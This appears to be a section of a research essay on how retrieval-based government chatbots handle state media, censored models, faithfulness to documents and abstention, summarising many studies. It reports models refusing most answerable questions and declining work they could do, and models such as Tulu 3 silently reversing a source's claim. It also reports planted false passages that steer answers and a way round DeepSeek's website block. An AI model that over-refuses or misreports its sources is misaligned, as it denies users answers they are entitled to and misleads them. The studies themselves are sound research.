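The most direct evidence on chatbots like Xinhua Yudian comes from *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, in which Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from web crawls of the kind developers use for training. They then had models answer questions about disputed territories with articles retrieved from different countries' state media in the prompt. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country the articles came from. Articles in English, which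 many of these outlets publish for foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, a dataset of questions in 49 languages about 251 territories that at least two countries claim. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) extends it by pairing each question with Wikipedia passages and labelling each passage's viewpoint. For Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa that Morocco claims, the search can draw on English, Spanish and Arabic articles. Testers can use the labels to check whether an answer follows the side that most of the retrieved passages support.

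Deciding which answers should count as correct is hard. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) had GPT-4o weigh the retrieved arguments before answering, which raised two measures of consistency by 15% and 19.6% over ordinary retrieval. Answers score higher on both measures when they name the country that controls the territory. But as Li and colleagues explain, Russian state media stress who controls land in the war with Ukraine, while Ukrainian media stress who owns it under international law. In such a dispute, scoring answers by control adopts one side's criterion.

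State media can also influence a model before any search, because the model's training text includes them. In English web crawls, the share of state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the recent jump to independent broadcasters blocking the crawlers. All state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but they account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages in a multilingual crawl. More than half of those Uyghur state media pages come from controlled outlets.

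If a chatbot answers a question in Uyghur, the retrieved article and the model's training may reflect the same official view. Removing the article might then leave the answer unchanged, even though state media shaped the answer both with and without it.

Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a model on a small amount of politically slanted data shifted its positions on other topics too. A retrieved article does not change the model's parameters, so any similar effect should end once the article is no longer in the prompt. There is little evidence on whether retrieval shifts a model's positions on other topics at all.

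### Models with political restrictions

An operator may build its chatbot on a model that avoids certain political subjects. *Echoes of Power* (2025) compared answers from ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. On its website, DeepSeek did not answer 12 questions, including whether Taiwan belongs to China and whether China is a democracy, and suggested changing the topic.

The block seemed to be in the website rather than the model, because DeepSeek sometimes began an answer before the standard message replaced it. An operator could avoid the block by running DeepSeek's published model on its own computers, but the model would still have whatever position it had learned in training.

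*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) asked models in English and Chinese about disputes between the United States and China. It now includes models from 2026. The results below cover China's claims in the South China Sea. Judging by the overall pattern, negative scores favour China's position.

| Model | Score in English | Score in Chinese | Refusals | Neutral answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
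| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.73 | −1.91 | 0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | −0.38 | −2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 0.22 | −0.54 | 0% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.27 | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.20 | −1.79 | 0% | 0% |

The first three models are Chinese and the other two are American. None of them refused to answer, but they started from very different positions. All 11 models scored lower in Chinese than in English, so a tester who switched the language of the question and the documents together would not know which had changed the answer.

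Neither study gave the models any documents, so whether a document can change a restricted model's stance remains untested in both. A tester could give DeepSeek the 2016 ruling in which an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and ask about those claims in each language with and without the ruling. The model might summarize the ruling, adopt its conclusion or dismiss it. Claude Opus 4 stopped refusing when it had arguments to read, but its refusals probably came from training to avoid taking sides. Documents might have less effect on a model that has learned one side's position.

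## Methods that keep the model to the documents

Operators have four ways to make a model follow its documents more closely: instructing it in the prompt, changing how the software picks each word, training the model further, or checking the finished answer. None of these methods tests whether a document is true, so they also make the model follow false documents more closely.

### Instructions in the prompt

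An instruction to keep to the documents costs almost nothing and works with commercial models that the operator cannot modify. How well it works depends on the wording of the task and the claims in the document.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models faithfully summarize documents that contradict what they have learned. It uses 940 pairs of short reports, and each report presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two reports in a pair differ only in the claim, which agrees with what models have learned in one report and contradicts it in the other. Models summarized each report, and another model judged whether the summary gave the claim as written. A summary also counted as faithful if it gave the claim and then added a clearly separate disclaimer.

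Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 66.7% of the claims that contradicted its training, 32.3 percentage points below its rate for claims that agreed with it. The same model had followed nearly every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's trivia test. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference, because the reports included health misinformation and social prejudice, which developers train models not to spread. On political, moral and open scientific questions, the gap was close to zero. A chatbot would therefore mostly pass on a party archive's political claims unchanged, but it might not do the same with a health ministry's false claim about a vaccine.

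When Claude did not summarize a claim faithfully, it usually refused to summarize it, which a user can see. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, more often reversed the claim. After one stage of its training, it stated the opposite of the source without comment in 46.9% of cases on safety-related subjects. A citizen would then read the opposite of what the approved document says, next to a link to that document.

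Adding an explicit instruction to be faithful raised the median model's score by 8.8 points and GPT-4o's by 17.5, but five of the 15 models got worse. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim faithfully and then added a disclaimer. It lost 6.6 points, apparently because the instruction banned adding any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". Asking models to reason step by step before summarizing didn't help the larger ones. Llama 3.1 70B's score on the contradicting claims fell from 69.6% to 54.3%.

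### Changing how the model picks its words

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each position it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without it. It then combines the results:

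score = (1 + a) · logit with the document − a · logit without it

The operator chooses a, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Subtracting the second term lowers the score of whatever the model would have written without the documents.

Suppose that the model in the unemployment example considers only two answers. The bulletin makes 3% more likely but doesn't make it the favourite:

| | 3% (bulletin) | 8% (learned) |
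| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the bulletin | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| With the bulletin | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Combined, a = 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

At a = 1, the formula squares each figure's probability with the bulletin and divides the result by its probability without the bulletin. That gives 0.45²/0.30 = 0.675 for the official figure and 0.55²/0.70 ≈ 0.432 for the learned one. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.61 and 0.39, so the chatbot now answers 3%. Any value of a above about 0.31 would produce the same answer.

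Shi and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which Longpre and colleagues had replaced the answer with another name. With a = 1, LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. FLAN-T5 11B, which already followed passages well, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. Current models would probably gain as little, at least on simple questions.

A fixed value of *a* makes answers worse when the document and the model's memory don't conflict. In tests by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, it cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy on ordinary trivia from 81.4% to 58.5%. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens because the formula magnifies every difference the document makes, including small changes in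 how likely the model is to stop writing. Llama 3 8B gave the right answer and then kept copying from the passage. Qwen2.5 7B stopped too early and turned "Alexander Fleming" into "Alexander". A chatbot that stopped too early could report an unemployment rate of 3.5% as 3.

### Adjusting the strength to the conflict

Later methods try to intervene only where the document and the model's memory disagree. Zhou and colleagues train a small classifier to predict a conflict from the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the next. If the classifier predicts no conflict, the model writes normally. This raised Llama 2 7B's average score on six question sets from 56.9% to 71.4%, and its accuracy on the ordinary trivia rose slightly instead of falling sharply.

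Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, set the strength for each token based on how far the two sets of probabilities differ and how certain each set is. They report that Llama 3 70B's score on NQ-Swap rose from 55.7% to 88.3%. But when Jiang and colleagues ran the method on four smaller models, it did worse on average than ordinary decoding with every one of them.

| Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA | Ordinary decoding | CoCoA |
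| --- | --- | --- |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 54.4% | 39.0% |

Even the scores for ordinary decoding differ by 31 points, so the two teams must have used different prompts, scoring or versions of the model. The published formula can hardly explain a large gain on NQ-Swap, because it mixes the probabilities with and without the document using a weight between 0 and 1, which pulls the answer back towards memory. Jiang and colleagues describe a version with an added constant that raises the weight above 1. An operator would need to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

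*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) deals with passages that are only loosely relevant. One model correctly answered that the United States normalized relations with China on 1 January 1979, but after reading a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered 1978. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 also lost some correct answers in this way. The method keeps the choice the model made without the document if the document hardly changes the probabilities and the model was already confident. Otherwise it uses the document, and falls back on a contrastive formula only if the model is still unsure. Tao and Agrawal found that it rarely needed the formula.

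All these methods need the model's internal scores, which services that return only text don't provide. Jiang and colleagues name GPT-4 and Claude as examples. GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude, so it couldn't use these methods. An operator with an open model on its own computers could, if it accepted the extra computation of running the model twice for each token.

### Steering the model from inside

An operator with an open model can also change its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, before it produces the scores. Bae and colleagues tried this with small Llama 3 models on programming tasks. They told a model that a Python function in its solution no longer existed and asked it to solve the task again. The models mostly kept using the function.

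To detect such conflicts, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from one layer's activations whether the model would answer from memory or from the prompt. They trained it on questions about capitals and Olympic champions and tested it on code. Its accuracy on code reached 80.65% at the best layer of the largest model (8 billion parameters) but stayed near chance (50%) at most layers. The classifier seems to have learned mainly what conflicts look like in trivia questions.

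To steer the model, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between prompts with a conflict and prompts without one. They kept the part of that difference that lay along the classifier's direction, then added it to the activations or subtracted it. With the classifier from the trivia questions, this changed whether the 8B model's code followed its memory or the prompt in 12.6% of cases. The paper's abstract describes this figure as an improvement over a random baseline, but its results table lists it as the success rate. Steering towards memory worked in 25.0% of cases, while steering towards the prompt, which the operator of a chatbot that relies on approved documents would want, worked in only 9.2%.

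Zahraei and colleagues had more success with Gemma 3 27B. They found that its activations for claims it accepted and claims it rejected differed almost entirely along one direction. Pushing the activations along a corresponding direction raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93%. Summarizing is much closer than writing code to what a document-based chatbot does. But the result comes from one model, and they tested the related step of removing the direction on only 30 documents.

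### Further training

Training changes the parameters, so its effect doesn't depend on a prompt or on running the model twice. The usual approach is to reward a model for giving the document's answer. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write passages and questions from facts in Wikidata, which gave them 10,000 training questions without human labelling. Some passages state the answer directly, some require several steps of reasoning, and some are mixed with unrelated passages. In others, the researchers replaced the true answer with a false one, so that a model relying on memory would get the question wrong.

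The model writes its reasoning, a full answer and then a short answer. It gets one point if the short answer matches the passage. Full answers are harder to grade automatically, so the researchers give the model its own full answer in place of the passage and ask the question again. If the model still reaches the right short answer, it gets a second point for the full answer. It gets a third point for using the correct format. Without the reward for full answers, models tended to copy fragments of the passage and lose the ability to write at length.

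Si and colleagues report that the training improved Llama 3 8B's overall score by 22.6% across 11 tasks. Their comparison with an older method, Context-DPO, suggests that faithfulness on one task may not carry over to another. Context-DPO trains a model on pairs of faithful and unfaithful short answers. It raised the same model's accuracy on questions with false passages from 58.2% to 72.9%, but lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of faithfulness from 52.0% to 37.5%.

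Other projects differ mainly in where they get their training examples. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides passages with swapped names, like those of Longpre and colleagues. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) produces unfaithful answers by disabling the parts of a model that fetch information from its input, then trains the model to tell these answers from faithful ones. Its tests covered only questions the documents could answer, but *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that most errors by 39 models came from answering when the documents were insufficient.

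An operator may also have to undo some of the developer's training. Many developers finish by training the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Zahraei and colleagues found that this stage widened Tulu 3 70B's gap between agreeable and disagreeable claims from 4.2 to 31.2 points. They suspect that the pairs often marked a faithful summary of an objectionable text as the worse answer. When they rebuilt the pairs to favour faithful summaries and repeated the stage on a model of their own, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Leaving out the safety examples instead narrowed the gap by less than two points and cut the model's score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4.

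### Checking the finished answer

Reviewing the draft can catch unsupported statements that the other methods miss. Software splits the draft into sentences and pairs each with the passage it cites. A second model checks whether the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. If a sentence fails, the system can delete it, ask for a new draft or withhold the answer. Khandelwal and colleagues used MiniCheck, a program of this kind, to score how well answers agreed with their sources.

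A reversed claim, like those that Tulu 3 wrote, should fail this check. But an answer can mislead even if the cited passage supports every sentence in it:

| Fault | What the document contains | What the answer contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | Unemployment is 3%, not counting people who have stopped looking for work | "Unemployment is 3%." |
| Selective quotation | An auditor's remark that the survey "would be reliable if it covered rural districts" | The auditor writes that the survey "would be reliable". |
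| Misleading emphasis | Employment rose in two regions and fell in ten | Three sentences about the two regions, then a brief mention of the others |

The check passes these answers because it compares each of their sentences with the passage but doesn't look for what they leave out. An operator could also list the passage's main points and look for each one in the answer. But a short answer has to leave out most of a document, so someone must decide which points matter. The amount and the exceptions are obvious candidates when the document describes a fee, but choosing the main points of an auditor's report on the government is a political decision.

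The checking model's own training can also distort its verdicts, as happened with the grader in Sun and colleagues' tests. Zahraei and colleagues had 19 open models do the same kind of checking by choosing one of three labels for whether a document supported a claim. On safety-related subjects, the models were on average 33 points less faithful to the document when its claim contradicted their training. The difference was 13.2 points for factual and mathematical claims and under one point for political and moral ones.

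### When the document is false

Most tests of faithfulness count a false answer as correct if the passage contains it. To get a perfect score on NQ-Swap, a model has to repeat every false name. Telling a model to use only the document also makes it repeat false answers, as Jeripity Venkata's trivia test showed. Checking those answers against their citations would not catch them.

Jiang and colleagues measured the trade-off directly. For each model, they picked facts that it reliably knew and facts that it reliably got wrong. They gave it true passages for the facts it got wrong, and passages with a swapped-in false answer for the facts it knew. Then they varied the document's weight t:

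p ∝ (probability without the document)^(1 − t) · (probability with it)^t

At t = 0 the model ignores the document, and at t = 1 it decodes normally. Context-aware decoding corresponds to t = 1 + a. The table shows how often the models gave the true answer as t rose from 0 to 0.75.

| Model | Memory wrong, document true | Memory right, document false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 71% | 92% → 18% |
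| Llama 3 Instruct | 0% → 92% | 82% → 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% → 66% | 72% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% → 73% | 74% → 4% |

The setting that lets a true document correct the model also lets a false one mislead it. With ordinary decoding, the base models in the study gave the true answer against a false passage in only 1% to 5.25% of cases. Context-aware decoding with a = 1 brought this below 1%. It had little resistance left to remove, because simply putting the document in the prompt had already removed most of it. (The scoring required an exact match, so some of these failures were true answers with extra words.)

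Jiang and colleagues' own method is meant to give more weight to whichever source deserves it. If the document makes the model more certain of its first choice, the method shifts the answer further towards the document. Otherwise, it shifts the answer back towards the model's memory. With this method, the four base models gave the true answer in 15.75% to 33.25% of cases when the passage was false. When the document was right and memory was wrong, Llama 3 8B improved and the other three lost two to four points.

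However, the model's certainty is a weak guide to whether its answer is true. In the unemployment example, the probability of the model's first choice falls from 0.70 to 0.55 when it reads the bulletin. The method would therefore slightly favour the model's memory and answer 8%, even if the bulletin were right. The false passages in the test also had only a name changed. A false bulletin whose text was written to support its figure would probably make the model more certain, and the method would then strengthen the bulletin's effect.

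Training also involves choosing how far the model should trust a document over its own memory. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) points out that earlier methods made models rely less on memory but also made them accept flawed documents blindly. It claims to reduce both errors by comparing the model's knowledge with the document fact by fact. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) instead rewards correct answers, whichever source they come from. During training, the model answers each question with and without a document. If the answer from memory earns a higher reward, the training makes that answer more likely even when the document is in the prompt.

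| Method, tested on questions with misleading documents | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No document supplied | 25.8% |
| Document supplied, no extra training | 8.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with documents | 19.7% |
| Training on when to fall back on memory | 37.3% |

The researchers report no loss of accuracy when the documents were right. But someone has to write the list of correct answers that this training needs. If the list gives unemployment as 3%, the training rewards the model for rejecting documents that give 8%, even if 8% is correct.

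## What happens when the search finds nothing useful

Methods that tie a model to its documents depend on the search finding a passage that answers the question. Often there isn't one. Suppose a citizen asks the invented country's chatbot for the unemployment rate among people under 25. The model learned a figure of 20% from foreign newspapers, but the collection doesn't contain one. The possible answers depend on what the search returns:

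| Case | What the search returns | Abstaining | Answering from memory | Stretching the passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No passage | Nothing | "I have no information on this." | "About 20%." | Impossible |
| Irrelevant passage | A page about youth hostels | "I have no information on this." | "About 20%", perhaps with a link to the hostels page | Unlikely |
| Related passage without the answer | The bulletin, which gives 3% for the whole workforce | "The bulletin gives only the overall rate." | "About 20%." | "3%." |
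| Official silence | An article praising a job scheme, because the state has never published the figure | "My documents give no figure." | "About 20%." | "The government has youth unemployment under control." |

The index doesn't record why a document is missing, so the software treats official silence like any other gap.

### Setting a threshold

An operator sets a minimum similarity score, or threshold, which lets some useless passages through and blocks some useful ones. Suppose citizens ask 1,000 questions and the collection has answers to 700 of them. The operator tries a loose threshold and a strict one. When the model gets a useless passage, it answers from memory 40% of the time.

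| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered questions that pass | 95% of 700 = 665 | 80% of 700 = 560 |
| Covered questions refused | 35 | 140 |
| Uncovered questions that pass | 20% of 300 = 60 | 5% of 300 = 15 |
| Unsanctioned answers from memory | 40% of 60 = 24 | 40% of 15 = 6 |

The strict threshold prevents 18 unsanctioned answers, but it also makes the chatbot refuse 105 more questions that it could have answered from the collection, almost six for each answer prevented. A passport office would probably consider that too many refusals, though a party archive might accept them.

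Similarity thresholds detect some gaps in a collection much better than others. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested one on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with three sets of 100 questions. The threshold kept 91% of the answerable questions and rejected 88% of those on subjects outside the collection. But it rejected only 28% of the unanswerable questions on subjects the collection did cover. The best-matching passages for these questions had an average similarity of 0.56, close to the 0.60 for answerable questions, while the average for outside subjects was 0.44.

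At those rates, 12% of the questions on outside subjects and 72% of those on familiar subjects would pass. The loose threshold's 20% pass rate would be realistic only if about 40 of the 300 uncovered questions were on familiar subjects. If all 300 were, 216 would pass, and the chatbot would give 86 unsanctioned answers instead of 24. The question about young people's unemployment is on a familiar subject, because the collection has plenty of text about unemployment.

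A threshold that works for one collection may fail for another. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) compared several ways of scoring passages by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one (0.5 is no better than guessing). A question-answering model that also scores "no answer" reached 0.86 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, but 0.70 on MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions. A model that reads the question and passage together reached 0.63 on SQuAD and 0.83 on MS MARCO. Each model did best on the kind of data it was trained on, so an operator has to set the threshold using questions about its own documents.

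### When a useless passage blocks a correct answer

The 40% in the example is an assumption, and the real share depends on the model and its instructions. A useless passage can also stop a model from giving an answer it learned in training.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, first asked six models questions without documents and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They then asked related multiple-choice questions, with "unknown" as one of the options, and added one to four irrelevant passages. For example, a question about someone's occupation came with passages about other occupations. The table shows how often the models chose "unknown" on one set of trivia questions that they had already shown they could answer.

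| Model | Told to combine the passages with its own knowledge | Told more firmly to use its own knowledge | Told to state its own knowledge first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 23.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

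Firmer instructions brought most of the answers back, so the passages had not erased what the model had learned. Cheng and colleagues suspect the cause is how developers train models to follow instructions. The training examples reward answering either from a supplied text or from memory, but seldom from both.

A relevant passage can have the same effect if it contains only part of the information needed to answer the question. On questions about invented organisms, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 23.9% of the time without a passage and 62.7% of the time with one meant to complement its knowledge. The researchers checked 200 questions that the model answered correctly without a passage but got wrong with one. In 93.5% of them, it had relied on the passage and the answer options, sometimes answering that the information was insufficient.

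Cheng and colleagues report that models disregarded their learned answer in over 60% of cases involving scientific knowledge. On everyday knowledge, GPT and Llama models still got up to 80% right when given irrelevant passages. Jeripity Venkata overstates the finding by applying the 60% figure to every subject and to any passage, however irrelevant. Jeripity Venkata's example is a passage about medieval poetry placed before a question about a film's director, but the irrelevant passages in the experiment were much closer to the question.

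This suppression is useful to an operator that wants no answers from memory. The models said "unknown" even though they were instructed to use what they had learned, and government chatbots are usually instructed not to. But the test offered "unknown" as a choice, and a chatbot that writes freely may be less likely to decline.

### A related passage without the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The bulletin with the overall rate is insufficient for the question about people under 25. Two passages that contradict each other are also insufficient, unless something in them resolves the contradiction.

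The definition doesn't require A′ to be true, so a bulletin with a false rate for young people would count as sufficient.

To test whether software could apply the definition, the researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand. They deliberately made the set hard, using passages that mention the right person but omit the fact in question, for example. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels (about eight errors). Searching the passage for the correct answer's wording matched 81%, but an operator can't do that for a real question because it doesn't have the correct answer in advance.

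Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to sort three sets of test questions, two of which often require combining facts from several passages. In one of those two, Gemini classified the passages as insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, although the set's creators had chosen the passages and meant the questions to be answerable.

When the passages were insufficient, models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Otherwise, they tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions with several steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave fewer correct answers.

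Adding passages made all three models abstain less. Claude abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed (34.4% to 31.2%), while Gemini's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this decrease is welcome, because many of the passages contained the answer. But the wrong answers on insufficient passages suggest that models are also more likely to answer when given any text at all.

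A model can answer correctly for several reasons even when the passage doesn't contain enough information. Some questions allow only yes or no, so a guess is right half the time. In other cases, the model combines a fact from the passage with one it remembers. For example, one question asked which role an actress in a certain film had played in a television series. The passage listed the film's actresses, but the model had to recall the role.

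Joren and colleagues count a correct answer as a success even if the retrieved documents don't contain it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test with 18 "canaries", questions whose answers its designers had confirmed were missing from the collection. A system that answers a canary loses points even if the answer is right, because the answer must have come from somewhere other than the documents. An operator interested only in accuracy would credit such answers, but one that wants the chatbot to keep to approved sources would penalize them.

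### Answering selectively

Joren and colleagues use two signals to decide when a model should refuse to answer. The first is whether a smaller model labels the passages sufficient, and the second is the answering model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. For commercial models, they get this estimate by asking for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. They don't have the model refuse whenever the passages are insufficient, because that would throw away the correct answers it can still give in those cases.

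A logistic regression turns the two signals into a predicted risk of a wrong answer, and the system refuses to answer if that risk is above a cutoff the operator chooses. A stricter cutoff makes the answers more reliable but lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

Adding the sufficiency label to the model's own confidence raised accuracy on the questions it answered by 2% to 10%. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 27B on one question set when it answered only the questions it was most confident about, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. The label made no difference on a harder set, where Gemma got 18.4% right overall.

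The method lets the model answer from memory when that answer is likely to be right. An operator that wants only sanctioned answers would have to block every answer for which the search results are labeled insufficient, and accept that the chatbot will answer fewer questions.

Checking the model's finished answer may also fail to reveal that its sources were inadequate. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested four methods that read the finished answer, using questions about fabricated news that no model could have learned. The methods ranked a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient one only slightly more often than chance, with scores from 0.503 to 0.520.

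### How well models decline

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether document-based systems decline to answer when the search finds nothing useful. That year, *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reported that six models struggled to do this in English and Chinese, and *Knowing When You Don't Know* introduced NoMIRACL, a multilingual dataset for testing it. Models have since become much better at answering questions, but their ability to decline hasn't improved as much.

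*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions leave out necessary information, and others are about events after the model's training. Llama models with 405 billion parameters abstained about as often as those with 8 billion. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built on. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the extra training is the cause, because it rewards correct final answers and gives models little reason to admit that there isn't one.

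A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. Instructions can work very well under the right conditions. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models five passages that ranked high in the search but didn't contain the answer. When told to abstain if the information was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. They had to fill in a form with a field for "answer" or "abstain", and having to make that choice explicitly may explain part of the result.

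The same instruction failed when a false name was planted as the answer in one of the five passages. The models then answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name.

Models can also decline too often. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and passages so that some became unanswerable while others stayed answerable despite a small flaw. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. A government chatbot that behaved this way would look very safe in a test made up only of unanswerable questions.

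Muhamed and colleagues also required models to give the right reason for refusing, such as missing information or a contradiction. With a single document, the best model was Claude 4 Sonnet, which did this 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best score by any model was 47.4%. The scores for several documents are more relevant to a chatbot that searches a large collection, because it usually works with several passages.

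Further training to abstain can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested a small model that other researchers had trained to abstain. It correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to explain what is missing when it declines, which makes a refusal more useful, but in the tests by Thakur and colleagues this model also attempted fewer answerable questions after training.

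### Recent events

*DeclineCraft* also measures, more directly than most studies, what happens when something is too new for both the documents and the model. It uses the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding items. The search covered a copy of a fan-written encyclopaedia of the game from 31 March 2025. The researchers wrote 700 questions that this copy could answer and 300 about things documented only later, such as the protection a horse gets from copper armour. They tested 27 models, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

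| | Correctly declined the 300 unanswerable questions | Accuracy on the 700 answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Thakur and colleagues found that a single search more than tripled the rate of correct refusals on unanswerable questions. Joren and colleagues found that passages made models abstain less, but they counted abstentions on all questions, including those that the passages answered, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A search gives the model something to compare the question with. In Thakur and colleagues' example, passages about leather, iron, gold and diamond armour let the model detect that copper isn't on the list.

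In this experiment, searching again when the first search found nothing useful raised accuracy by less than one point and made wrong answers more likely. Each search brings in more text that resembles an answer. One model first declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra searches from that of the extra text.

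Many of the failures were what Thakur and colleagues call premise denial, rather than invented figures. In premise denial, the model treats something missing from its sources as something that doesn't exist. Qwen3 32B, for example, claimed that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give no protection, when it actually gives four points. Without a search, reasoning step by step made premise denial more common. Eight of 13 models correctly declined fewer questions when they reasoned first, and they answered most of the questions they no longer declined by denying the premise.

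The test covers one game, and the prompt didn't mention that the game might have changed. But the same mistake would be much more serious in a government chatbot. Suppose a factory explodes in the morning and the ministry publishes nothing until evening. If the chatbot tells a citizen at noon that there was no explosion, its answer will look like an official denial even though no official wrote it.

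### Silence and other gaps

An official collection covers some subjects better than others. An office can publish a passport fee as soon as it has set one, but a statement about a prison riot may need approval from several ministries and lawyers, each with a reason to delay or shorten it. On some subjects, the government may decide to publish nothing. A closed collection is therefore likely to lack answers to many of the questions for which citizens most want an answer that doesn't depend on rumour.

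Sensitive questions are also hard to catch with a similarity threshold. A government that won't publish a death toll usually publishes plenty of other text about the same event, such as reports of a minister's visit, the rescue work and a promised inquiry. The search finds these passages because they are about the right event. Based on the Raspberry Pi test's figures, most such questions would pass the threshold, and the model itself would then have to detect that the toll was missing.

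Gaps in minority languages have a more ordinary cause, which is the cost of translation. Suppose an agency publishes 1,000 pages in the national language and has money to translate 50. A speaker of the minority language may then get no answer to a question that the other 950 pages cover. An embedding model that handles both languages can close much of this gap by finding the national-language page, which the chatbot then translates. But the translation is new text that no official has approved. Similarity scores may also be lower across languages, in which case a threshold set for the national language would make the chatbot refuse more questions in the minority language.

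Recent events can combine all three problems. After an attack in a minority region, the first official statement may be late, short and only in the national language.

### Refusal or memory

When the retrieved passages don't answer a question, the operator can have the chatbot refuse or let it answer from its training. For a question about a fee, both the operator and the citizen are usually better off with a refusal, because a fee learned in training may be years out of date and the agency would be responsible for it. The chatbot can reply, "I can't find this fee, but here is the office's telephone number," and the citizen then only has to call.

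The model's memory is a better fallback where mistakes do little harm and answers rarely change. If someone asks what "notarized" means and no official page explains it, a model can define the word correctly, and refusing would only make the service look stupid. An operator that allows this could mark such answers as general information without an official source. Otherwise users will assume the answers came from an approved page, particularly if the software links to whatever the search returned.

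The operator's interests and the citizen's may conflict over the youth unemployment rate. A government that has withheld the rate would want the chatbot to refuse to answer, since the 20% figure the model learned is what the government kept out of the collection. A citizen who can't open foreign news sites might find that figure very useful, though it may be old and comes with no source to check.

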